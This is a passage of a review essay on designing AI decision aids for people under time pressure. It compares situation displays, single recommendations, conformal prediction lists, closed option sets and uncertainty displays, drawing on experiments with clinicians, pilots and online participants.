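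Suppose that, given a correct assessment of the situation, the aid chooses the right action 95 percent of the time and the person does so 90 percent of the time. If the aid's assessment is correct in 70 percent of cases, as in the icing study, a display that only describes the situation does better than one that recommends an action if it raises the person's chance of escaping the aid's errors by at least 12 percentage points. If the assessment is correct in 90 percent of cases, the required increase is 45 points, which would be hard to achieve. If a deadline cuts the person's rate of correct choices from 90 percent to 70, the required increase for the aid with 70 percent accuracy rises from 12 points to 58.

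The case for situation displays is strongest when the aid is often wrong and the person has the skill and time to choose well. It weakens as aids improve, unless the remaining errors are especially harmful.

### More automation and harder falls

The icing study is one of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues on the degree of automation. They expected more automation to help while it works and to hurt when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

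Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the aids in each experiment twice, once from least to most automated and once by how well people performed with them. Aids tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. The researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau is 1 if more automation always came with better performance, −1 if it always came with worse performance, and 0 if the two were unrelated.

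In the 16 experiments that measured routine performance, tau averaged 0.51. In the nine that measured performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, it averaged −0.34. More automation also tended to reduce people's workload and their awareness of the situation, but those results were mixed. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

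The researchers then picked out six experiments that compared aids that only analyse information with aids that choose an action. In these experiments, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay aware enough to take over when the machine fails. These results are the main statistical support for aids that describe the situation without naming an action.

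The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. According to the meta-analysis's table, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the icing study was not one of them. Breakdowns also differ from bad advice, because people can usually tell when an aid stops working, but an aid that reports ice in the wrong place seems to be working normally. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, and the overall effect on awareness was weaker.

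### Does it hold for experienced operators?

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that these four show little of the pattern. More automation improved routine performance for the pilots in the icing experiment. It made no difference to air traffic controllers, either in routine work or after a breakdown. Military personnel who supervised simulated drones did no better with more automation in one experiment and worse in another.

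Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) later tested the idea themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They put expert operators in a full simulation of a nuclear plant with realistic control tasks. As Wickens and colleagues describe it, the operators used computerised procedures to test the plant's pressure relief system, working by hand or with one of three degrees of automation, and at some point a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the faulty valve no worse and scored higher on a test of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

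Wickens and colleagues replied that only the valve had failed, not the aid. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid breaks down or gives wrong advice, and the computerised procedures did neither. A working aid could well make a broken valve easier to deal with.

They also disputed the awareness test, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. In their own ratings, the operators did report more trouble staying in touch with the process as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed those ratings too easily. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it might have missed a real effect.

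The first objection seems right, because a failing plant and a failing aid were clearly separate things in this study. The plant study therefore can't refute the lumberjack effect, but there is still a gap in the evidence from experienced operators. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex workplaces. The dispute also bears only indirectly on the choice between describing and recommending, because the plant study varied how much of a procedure the computer took over.

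### Flags and instructions in mental-health emergencies

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam and colleagues, 2022) reports a more direct comparison that changes only the form of the advice. In a web-based experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose whether to call for medical or police help in mental-health crises. Some had no AI advice, while others had advice from a biased or an unbiased system. The advice was either prescriptive, recommending a response, or descriptive, only flagging the case.

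Without advice, participants' decisions showed no bias. With prescriptive advice from the biased system, both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often when the emergency involved an African-American or Muslim man. With descriptive flags from the same system, their decisions remained unbiased.

This is good evidence that a recommendation can pull people towards an answer they would not have chosen, and that professional training doesn't prevent it. It is weaker evidence that people use descriptions well, because participants would also have kept their original decisions if they had ignored the flags. Ignoring biased advice was the best choice in this task, since their own judgement was already unbiased. Where people's unaided judgement is poor, a flag that doesn't change their decisions protects them from the aid's errors but also deprives them of its help.

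Descriptive wording can also imply a recommendation. If a dispatch centre sends police whenever a case has a violence flag, the flag is in practice an instruction to send police.

### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

Most aids that explain themselves give reasons for their own answer. Miller has proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the aid supplies evidence and the person supplies or selects the hypotheses. Mastrianni and colleagues describe this approach as closer to how people reason when they look for the best explanation of what they see.

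In the trauma room, a physician who suspects internal bleeding might select that hypothesis. The aid would list the findings that support it, such as a fast pulse and a bruised abdomen, beside those that count against it, such as a steady blood pressure. She could then do the same for a head injury and compare the two. The aid would not recommend a diagnosis, so she would have no answer to copy. It would also show the findings against her own theory whether or not she looked for them, which matters because people in a hurry tend to look for evidence that they are right.

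The drawback is how much the physician has to read. Three hypotheses, with four findings for and four against each, make 24 items, and in the transfusion experiment she would have had 30 seconds after the report ended to go through them. An aid that waits for her to name a hypothesis also can't help with one she hasn't thought of. An aid that proposes the hypotheses avoids this problem but starts to steer her.

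Early tests of such support mostly measured outcomes other than errors under pressure. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina on decisions about nutrition. People who saw the AI's explanations without its recommendations learned more than people with no AI, while people who saw a recommendation after making their own decision did not. This suggests that people think harder about information when no answer comes with it, but the participants were crowd workers and the benefit was in learning.

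In another study that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, some intensive care and emergency physicians preferred a summary of the information to a risk score, because the summary helped them form and test hypotheses and did not challenge their authority. The study did not examine whether the summary improved their decisions. Researchers have also tried a related idea called process support with pilots choosing where to divert a flight. The aid supplies information throughout the decision and may add a recommendation towards the end, to confirm or challenge what the pilot already has in mind. The pilots disagreed about whether the recommendations were useful.

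Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, examined how such information enters a decision. They built seven displays for treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. For each patient, the computer found similar patients in past hospital records. One display listed what was typical and unusual about the current patient compared with them. Another let the doctor select a treatment plan, then showed how often doctors had given it to similar patients and how high those patients' risk had been. This second design is close to Miller's proposal, with the plan in place of the hypothesis.

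Twenty-five physicians each worked through four difficult cases while thinking aloud, three with a display and one without. Some information helped them resolve contradictions in the case, some made them consider alternatives, and some led them to prefer a particular plan. The study had only five or six decisions for each display in each case, and no agreed right answer, so it could not show whether any display reduced mistakes. The sessions lasted 30 to 45 minutes, which is far from the conditions of an emergency.

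The sepsis displays also show how hard it is to present evidence without recommending anything. When patients on one plan had done significantly better than the others, the display highlighted the difference, and Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that a physician could infer a recommendation from it. That inference could be wrong because doctors give stronger drugs to sicker patients, so patients on a drug may have done badly because they were sicker to begin with. A physician who notices this can discount the figure, but one in a hurry may read it as evidence against the drug.

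### The trauma-room experiment

The transfusion experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues compared an information display with one that made recommendations, using clinicians trained for the work and working under time pressure. The researchers first asked 19 physicians what an aid should show. Seventeen wanted it to recommend interventions, 15 wanted the probability that the patient needed one, 15 wanted the patient data behind the result, and only three wanted to know how well the aid performed. In interviews, nine physicians helped refine the display, which marked abnormal findings and used colour to show changes in vital signs.

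Each clinician worked through three cases without an aid, three with the information display and six with the same display plus recommendations. The information appeared on the screen as the voice read it out, and the recommendations came at the end. The order of the three conditions varied between groups of clinicians.

The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, using past patients whom a statistical model had placed near the borderline for a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Two physicians independently judged whether each transfusion candidate had needed blood, and the researchers dropped the cases on which the physicians disagreed. For neurosurgery, the researchers treated whatever the patient had actually received as the right answer, which is a less reliable standard because surgeons can be wrong.

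One clinician had trouble with the videos, so the analysis covers 34 people. Each made two decisions in each of 12 cases, giving 816 decisions in all. The researchers compared the odds of a right decision, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations against no aid | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
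| Information alone against no aid | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

For a clinician who is right 55 percent of the time without an aid, the recommending display's odds ratio of 1.80 would raise accuracy to about 69 percent, and the 1.26 for information alone would raise it to about 61 percent. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. But the confidence interval for information alone runs from 49 percent to 71 percent for the same clinician, so that display could be slightly harmful or very useful. The experiment also tested it on only 204 decisions, compared with 408 for the recommending display.

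The last row of the table does not show a clear difference between the two displays, so the table does not show that recommendations work and information doesn't. Neither display made clinicians slower, and they ran out of time in only eight of the 816 decisions.

The timing of the answers also complicates the result. In about half of the decisions, clinicians chose their first answer after hearing the ambulance report and vital signs but before hearing the examination findings. They changed their answers in only 89 instances (11 percent). Most had settled on a final answer before the voice finished, which was before any recommendation appeared. The accuracy of the final answers depended on when clinicians gave them.

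| | Answered during the report | Answered after the report |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 56% right | 55% right |
| Information alone | 55% right | 65% right |
| Information and recommendations | 64% right | 68% right |

The two displays were the same until the report ended, yet clinicians with the recommending one were already ahead by nine percentage points, 64 percent to 55. Part of this gap comes from how decisions were counted. When a recommendation led someone to correct an early mistake, the mistake was dropped from the left column and the correction was counted in the right one. The published counts include only 16 such corrections, and adding them back as early mistakes lowers the 64 percent to about 61, still well above 55.

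The stricter count of reliance showed that clinicians seldom switched to the advice. Their switches produced a net gain of only 13 right decisions out of 408, or about three percentage points. Others gave their first answer only after seeing the recommendation, which may have helped some of them. Even so, much of the recommending display's advantage seems to have come before clinicians saw a recommendation. That early advantage may have been luck, or some clinicians may have paid closer attention because they expected to compare their answer with the machine's.

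Clinicians who used the information display were right 65 percent of the time when they answered after the report, but did no better than unaided clinicians when they answered during it. A situation display might help only once it is complete and the person has had a moment to read it. The experiment can't confirm this, because the clinicians chose when to answer, and those who waited may have differed from those who didn't or faced different cases.

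The experiment can't settle the case for situation displays, mainly because the researchers put errors into the recommendations but not into the findings on the display. The icing study and the meta-analysis suggest that a situation display gives up some benefit in routine use in exchange for smaller losses when the aid fails. Without errors in the display, the experiment can measure only the benefit given up in routine use.

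The study also did not test recommendations in their riskiest form. Every recommendation came with the supporting information and arrived after the clinician had heard the whole case, so it worked more like a second opinion than an instruction. An aid that displayed "transfuse" at the start of the case might have had different effects. Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve said they had ignored them. Several of those who considered them said that a conflicting recommendation made them stop and reconsider. Information alone may not have this effect, which is an argument for adding a recommendation when there is time to think about it.

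The clinicians worried that recommendations could bias them, but few worried that the information would, and one expected it to be "pretty objective". The icing pilots' experience suggests that this confidence could be harmful. A display can also mislead by leaving something out. The display in this experiment marked findings as normal or abnormal but did not show which examinations the team had yet to do. On such a display, a child whose abdomen nobody has examined can look much the same as a child whose abdomen is uninjured. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest showing which information is missing, so that physicians can decide whether to wait for it.

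## Aids that offer several options

A recommendation can prompt a physician to reconsider, but it also pulls her towards one answer. A situation display avoids this by leaving her to think of the possible actions herself. An aid that offers several options falls between the two, because it narrows the possibilities and lets the person choose among the rest. Such aids are at levels 2 and 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

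Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital short of breath, and an aid estimates how likely each diagnosis is. A ranked list would put the most likely diagnosis first, perhaps with a probability beside each entry. A fixed-size list would name the same number of diagnoses, say three, for every patient. A variable-size list might name one diagnosis when the evidence is clear and four when it isn't. Designers can rank the diagnoses in a list of either size.

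Some aids display the actions that stay within given limits, instead of using likelihoods to select options. A map for helicopter pilots might shade every point where the aircraft can turn without flying into bad weather. The pilot can see where she may go and still chooses the route herself.

A fixed-size list of three diagnoses includes two unnecessary entries when the case is obvious and may omit the right diagnosis when the case is baffling. Much of the recent research is about varying the list's length in a principled way.

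### How conformal prediction sets the length of a list

An AI that classifies cases usually gives each possible answer a number that looks like a probability. These numbers are often overconfident, so a hospital can't list diagnoses until their numbers add up to 80 percent and expect the list to include the correct one 80 percent of the time. Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to decide how long each list must be.

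Suppose the hospital has nine past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose records it did not use to train the AI. It scores each patient by subtracting from 1 the probability that the AI gave to the correct diagnosis, so a lower score means the AI did better. A patient whose correct diagnosis got 95 percent scores 0.05, and one whose correct diagnosis got 10 percent scores 0.90. In order, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.

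The hospital then decides how often it will accept a list without the right diagnosis, say 20 percent of the time. With *n* past cases and an error rate of *α*, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. A diagnosis goes on the list if its score is at most 0.70, meaning the AI gives it a probability of at least 0.30.

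| Diagnosis | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Heart failure | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Asthma | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| **List shown** | Pneumonia | Heart failure, pneumonia |

The method works because, if a new patient comes from the same population as the nine old ones, her score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the hospital ranks all ten patients together. Her score falls in one of the eight lowest places at least 80 percent of the time, and whenever it does, her correct diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the AI's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor AI produces longer lists, but they still contain the correct diagnosis at least 80 percent of the time. The argument fails if new patients differ from the old ones, as they may in an epidemic.

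Allowing fewer errors makes the lists longer. At a 10 percent error rate, the threshold is the ninth score, 0.90, so every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.10 is included, and the second patient's list now includes the blood clot. At 5 percent, the formula requires a tenth score, but there are only nine past patients, so the list has to include every diagnosis. A list can also be empty if the AI spreads its probabilities across so many diagnoses that none is probable enough to include.

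### What a physician can learn from the list

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that it is unclear how a person should use such a list. One difficulty is that the guarantee is an average over all patients. If a tenth of the hospital's patients are unusual, the lists might contain the right diagnosis for 84 percent of the ordinary patients and only 44 percent of the unusual ones, and still meet the 80 percent guarantee overall. A physician who applied the 80 percent figure to each patient would be too confident about the unusual ones, with whom she most needs help. Hullman and colleagues point out that even researchers sometimes call the guarantee "personalized".

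A plain list also doesn't show which of its entries is more likely. One patient might have a 65 percent chance of heart failure and a 31 percent chance of pneumonia, and another might have the two figures reversed. Both get the same list, so the physician can't tell from it that they may need different treatments. Say that treating pneumonia as heart failure does 50 units of harm and treating heart failure as pneumonia does 40. Treating the first patient for heart failure then does 0.31 × 50 = 15.5 units of harm on average, and treating her for pneumonia does 0.65 × 40 = 26, so she should be treated for heart failure. For the second patient, the figures are 32.5 and 12.4, so he should be treated for pneumonia.

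A doctor using an unranked list has a clear rule to follow only if she wants to guard against the worst case. She considers the worst harm each treatment could do under any diagnosis on the list, then picks the treatment for which that harm is smallest. In this example, she would treat both patients for pneumonia, because the worst-case harm is 40 rather than 50. This policy is defensible for a cautious hospital, but it does more harm on average to the first patient.

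Ranking the list would solve part of the problem, and showing calibrated probabilities would solve more of it. But calibration is hard when there are many possible answers, and it can fail in unfamiliar conditions, which is why designers turned to conformal prediction. Even calibrated probabilities would leave out anything that only the physician knows, such as that the patient has just taken a long flight and has a swollen leg, both of which make a blood clot more likely. Hullman and colleagues accept that people may not make ideal use of probabilities either, so experiments have to determine how useful a list is.

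### Do people choose better from a list?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared lists of varying length with lists that always had three entries. The researchers recruited 450 people online and gave each one of three tasks. The first was to recognise everyday objects in photographs taken from awkward angles and shown for about a fifth of a second. The second was to name the emotion in a Reddit comment, and the third was to say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw three-entry lists and 50 saw varying lists. The researchers told people how often the lists contained the right answer, let them choose answers that weren't listed, and set no time limit for responding.

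People with lists of varying length were more accurate than people with three-entry lists in all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant and of moderate size. They were also more accurate than people working alone in all three tasks, while people with three-entry lists clearly did better than those working alone in only two. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, so the advantage must come either from the varying lists being shorter on average or from their length signaling how hard the case is.

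The experiment is good evidence for varying lists over fixed ones, but not for options over a single recommendation, because nobody in it received a single recommendation every time. The varying lists helped most when they had only one entry, which is the same as a single recommendation. So the experiment was partly a test of an aid that recommends one answer when it is confident and gives several when it isn't.

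In two of the three tasks, people with lists were less accurate than the AI's first choice. This is because someone who always chooses from the list can be right only when it contains the right answer and she picks it. She matches the AI only if her chance of picking the right answer when it is listed is at least the AI's accuracy divided by the share of lists that contain the right answer.

| Task | AI's first choice right | Right answer on varying list | Average length | Success in picking needed to match the AI |
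|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 89% |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 73% |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 93% |

In the emotion task, people with varying lists were right 59.1 percent of the time. Even if all their right answers came from the lists, they picked the right answer at most 64 percent of the time when it was listed, well short of the 73 percent they needed. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the task with slightly longer lists, averaging 2.77 entries, accuracy fell to 56.9 percent. A list keeps answers that a single recommendation would leave out, but the person using it still has to recognise the right one.

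*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared lists of options with a single recommendation. Its 600 participants labelled photographs from 1,000 possible labels. Some had no help, some saw the AI's first choice, some saw its ten likeliest answers in order, and some saw a list of varying length. All of them could search the full set of labels, so those given advice could choose a different label. With ordinary photographs, the varying lists did no better than the other two kinds of advice and sometimes did worse. They had some advantage, especially when they were short, with photographs that the researchers had blurred or covered in artificial snow and frost, on which the AI made many more mistakes.

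As with situation displays, leaving more of the choice to the person helped mainly when the AI's single best answer was often wrong. Participants did not seem to notice the difference. When asked what they would pay to use their display again, they offered about the same amount for each kind and, if anything, too little for the varying lists.

### Closed lists

If people do worse than the AI because they choose badly, one remedy is to restrict their choices. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with 2,751 people who sorted pictures into 16 categories. In the closed version, people had to pick an answer from the AI's list, while the open version added an "Other" option that let them choose any category.

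People were more accurate with the closed version at every error rate worth using, even though they were bound to fail when the right answer was missing from the list. The open version let them choose an answer outside the list, but the results suggest that they did so more often when the list contained the right answer than when it didn't.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied the closed list to a series of connected decisions. They had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a wildfire on a map of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire spreads at random to some healthy tiles next to those still burning. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is out.

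An AI trained on the game scored each burning tile by how much good putting it out would do. The system rescaled these scores so that the best tile got 1 and the worst got 0. It then let the player select only tiles that scored within a set distance of the best, and faded out the rest. Suppose five tiles are burning, with scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0.91, 0.60 and 0. With a distance of 0.10, the player can choose among the first three. With a distance of 0 she has to do what the AI would do, and with a distance of 1 she can choose any burning tile. The system also added a small random bonus to the score of every tile but the best. This makes results change smoothly with the distance, so the best distance is easier to find by trial.

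Players did best at a distance of about 0.1, scoring 29.65 percent better than people who could choose any tile and 2.31 percent better than the AI playing alone. Both figures are based on a measure that is roughly the number of tiles lost to the fire. If unaided players lost 100 tiles, players with the restricted choice would lose about 70 and the AI alone about 72.

It is unusual for a person using an AI to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, but the AI accounts for 28 tiles of the 30-tile reduction. The players added the other two by choosing among actions that the AI had rated almost equally good.

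These players were arguably not in charge, because being in charge requires having an alternative to the AI's choice, and a closed list can take that away. The player can probably still select the right tile when the AI slightly misjudges which one is best, but not when it badly misjudges the situation, because the right tile then gets a low value and is left off the list.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez defend closed lists by pointing out that experts already work with systems that limit their choices, such as those that automatically stop pilots from taking certain actions. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a limit that stops a pilot from stalling an aircraft is based on physics that engineers understand well. The limit in the wildfire game is based on the AI's estimate of which action is best, which the person is supposed to check.

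Both experiments also suited closed lists unusually well. The people sorting pictures saw the same pictures as the AI, and the players saw the same map, so they had no extra knowledge that would justify choosing something outside the list. A real fire chief might know that a care home stands behind one of the faded tiles. Straitouri and colleagues mention this kind of knowledge as a reason to involve people at all, and they describe their game as a toy. They add that a system for high-stakes work would need to consider safety and fairness as well as the average score.

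A closed list might still be the best design for some work, if the aim is good results on average and the AI has proved reliable in similar conditions. Its users would then contribute to the decision, and whoever set the distance would be responsible for the options it ruled out.

### One route or all the possible routes

Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, tested a display of possible actions that pilots were free to ignore. Eight helicopter pilots, with an average of 1,500 flying hours, flew a simulator between targets while avoiding bad weather and watching their fuel. They used three displays in turn. The first showed only the helicopter, the targets and the weather. The second added a suggested route, the shortest safe one with no more than one turn. The third shaded every point where the pilot could make a single turn and still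 avoid the weather, and used rings to show how many kilometres each turning point would add.

The researchers then created two situations that the aids were not built for. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns, so neither aid could find it. In the other, a new area of bad weather appeared during the flight. All the displays showed it, but the aids left it out of their calculations, so the suggested route ran through it.

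| Pilots who chose the best route | Plain display | Suggested route | Possible routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two areas | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New bad weather | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Total | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

With a suggested route displayed, six of the eight pilots flew the long way round two areas of weather and missed a gap that all eight found with the plain display. One asked afterwards, "Why did I fly this way around?" In the other situation, the pilots could see that the suggestion led into bad weather and did not follow it exactly, but half of them still passed the weather on the side the suggestion favoured, even though that way was longer. A suggestion can apparently shape a decision even after the person has seen that it is wrong.

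The study had only eight pilots. The difference in the first situation is statistically significant, but the one in the second is not after correcting for the number of tests. The suggested route also helped on the course without unexpected weather. Pilots using it never overestimated how far their fuel would take them over the whole course, compared with four overestimates with the plain display and five with the display of possible routes.

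The experiment is stronger evidence against the single suggestion than for the set of options. The display of possible routes avoided the harm that the suggestion did, but pilots did just as well with the plain display, which offered no routes. Some also found the display of possible routes hard to learn, and one complained that "you must calculate and do too much".

Pilots nevertheless preferred the suggested route, and still rated it highly when new weather had made it plainly wrong. The researchers think that its convenience may have outweighed its faults, or that pilots did not realise how much it had harmed their decisions. A pilot who has missed a shorter route usually doesn't know it existed. An organisation that chose among these displays by asking its pilots which they preferred would probably have picked the one that led to the worst decisions.

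### When the best option is missing

Whoever draws up a list of options can sway the decision, even unintentionally, because an option left off the list may never come to mind. The second patient with breathing trouble had a 15 percent chance of a blood clot in the lung, which can kill quickly. The hospital's choice of a 20 percent error rate kept the clot off her list. The method uses the same threshold for every diagnosis, however dangerous it would be to miss. Hullman and colleagues describe interviews in which clinicians spoke of using such lists to rule out critical conditions, where an omission does the most harm.

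A single recommendation leaves out even more than a list does. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) examined how to classify Parkinson's disease and related disorders from patchy data. It evaluated lists of diagnoses, not doctors' decisions, and found that the lists kept many diagnoses that a rule naming one answer left out. The risk of omission is therefore no reason to go back to single recommendations. Lists also pose their own danger because they look complete. A physician who doubts a single recommendation knows that there must be alternatives, but one who sees three diagnoses may assume that someone has already considered the rest.

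Designers can make omissions rarer by making lists longer, but the lists can become too long for, say, a physician with a minute to decide. The photographs that Zhang and colleagues used included 20 distorted ones that were especially hard for the AI. Its ten most likely answers included the right one for only 8 of the 20. The lists that varied in length included it for 18, but they averaged about 30 entries for half of these photographs and 91 for the other half.

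In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) reported that people relied on an aid's list of answers much more when every answer on it was wrong. They measured reliance by how often a person's wrong answer came from the list. When the list holds only wrong answers, every choice from it counts as reliance, so some of the increase is built into the measure. Each group also had only 15 people. Still, the people in this study did not reliably notice when the right answer was missing.

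In the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, people chose from the varying lists about as often as the lists contained the right answer. In the emotion task, for example, both figures were 92 percent. This match doesn't establish good judgement, because people could have chosen outside the list the right number of times but in the wrong cases. If they had chosen outside the list at random in 8 percent of cases, they would have avoided a list that lacked the right answer in fewer than 1 case in 100.

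The helicopter pilots did much better. Seven of the eight found the gap between the two areas of weather, even though the display of possible routes left it out, just as the suggestion did. The pilots had two advantages over someone reading a list of diagnoses. The shaded points lay on top of a weather map, so the pilots could see what the aid had missed, and they were free to fly outside the shaded area. A list of diagnoses could offer something similar by allowing other answers and appearing beside the findings.

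Another safeguard is to draw the options from more than one source. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Each AI was right 70 percent of the time. Three AIs led to better decisions than one, but five brought no further improvement. When the AIs agreed, people tended to follow them even if the advice was wrong. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement left people confused.

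People gave the AIs' agreement too much weight, because all the AIs had learned from the same 500 examples and could easily share the same mistakes. A hospital that bought three similar systems might get the same error from all three, and their agreement would make the error more persuasive. Showing one alternative can be enough to reduce the influence of a wrong answer, so a short list may bring much of the benefit of a long one.

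### Experts who don't compare options

An older objection is that lists of options don't fit how experts think. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that they seldom compared options under pressure. A commander would usually recognise a fire as a familiar kind, think of an action that had worked before and imagine how it would go. She acted if she saw no problem, and otherwise adjusted the plan or thought of another. On this view, giving her a list of alternatives makes her compare options instead, which is slower and which she doesn't do as well.

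Friesen and colleagues describe the same habit in route planning, where a pilot may take the first safe route she finds and stop looking. They suspect that the pilots had grown used to being given a route, so when new weather ruled it out, they took the nearest workable version instead of planning a new one. An expert who works this way may treat the top option on a ranked list as the only recommendation, in which case the order of the list matters more than its contents.

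However, people can use a list without comparing its entries. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues chose a label first and then checked whether it was on the list. An expert could check her intended action the same way. If it is on the list, she goes ahead, and if it isn't, she has a reason to reconsider, as some clinicians in the transfusion experiment did when a recommendation contradicted them. This works well with two or three entries, but checking a long list takes more time and gives less reassurance, because a long list also contains many wrong answers.

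Klein's finding also describes what experts do, which may not be what would serve them best. Taking the first workable option is a good policy when options differ little or delay is harmful, but a worse one when a much better option is available and there is time to find it. The policy also depends on having seen many similar cases. A physician who meets a rare disease has no familiar pattern to recognise, so a list might suggest a possibility she would not have considered.

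There is little direct evidence on whether experts do better with options than with one recommendation. The helicopter experiment had only eight pilots, and most of the larger studies used members of the public. In a small trial of hypothesis-based support (de Vries, Franke and Schrills, *Can Less Be More?*), physicians and medical students did not differ significantly in how they responded to it.

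### Lists and deadlines

There is even less evidence on deadlines. Cresswell and colleagues let people take as long as they liked to answer. Friesen and colleagues told pilots to reach each target as fast as possible, but gave them no deadline for choosing a route. In the wildfire game, the fire spreads only after each choice, whereas a real fire spreads while the commander is thinking. The case for using option sets in emergencies therefore relies on what people did without a deadline.

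In the task about names, people with varying lists answered faster than both people with three-entry lists and people working alone. Lists made no clear difference to speed in the other two tasks. In the object task, people saw each photograph for only a fifth of a second, and varying lists improved their accuracy considerably. They could then think for as long as they wanted, so the task did not test them against a deadline, but the result suggests that a list can help someone who has had only a glimpse of the evidence.

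However, participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues took slightly longer with ten ranked answers or a list of varying length than with one answer or none. Lists of varying length are longest for the hardest cases, so people have the most to read when they already have the most to work out. The average response time doesn't show this extra burden, because the many one-entry lists keep the average low.

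The rule for deciding whether a check is worth the time also applies to lists. Suppose that a list makes a physician 5 percentage points more likely to choose correctly than a single recommendation would, that each error does 100 units of harm, and that the list takes eight more seconds to use. The list then prevents 5 units of harm on average. If the patient is stable and each second of delay does 0.2 units of harm, the delay adds only 1.6 units and the list is worth using. If the patient is bleeding heavily and each second does 1 unit, the delay adds 8 units and a single recommendation is better. A deadline may also shrink the 5-point advantage by making it harder for the physician to pick the right entry.

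For urgent work, a designer could cap the list at two or three entries and add a warning whenever the full list would have been longer. The warning would matter because the shortened list would no longer have the promised error rate. With the warning, the physician could see at a glance that the AI can't narrow the case down and that she should rely more on her own examination of the patient.

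## Aids that show how uncertain they are

An aid can show that it is unsure indirectly, by giving a long list of options, or directly, with a percentage, a coloured map or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Designers hope that people will follow the aid when its confidence is high and think for themselves when it is low. This works only if the displayed confidence is accurate and people can do better than the aid when its confidence is low.

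### Calibration and discrimination

An aid is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when it displays 90 percent, it should be right nine times in ten. Checking this takes many past cases with known answers, because a single case can't show how often the aid is right. The table shows three invented aids that each advise on 100 patients and are correct for 80 of them.

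| Aid | Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Varying | 90% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Varying | 65% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Overconfident | 99% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Overconfident | 85% | 40 | 26 | 65% |

The constant aid is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never changes, so a physician can't use it to decide which answers to doubt. It lacks discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The varying aid is calibrated and also discriminates. The overconfident aid discriminates just as well, but its confidence is too high.

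The AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The constant aid scores 0.5 and the other two score 0.69. For calibration, researchers often average the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, weighted by the number of cases. This average is zero for the constant and varying aids and 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 20 = 13.4 percentage points for the overconfident one.

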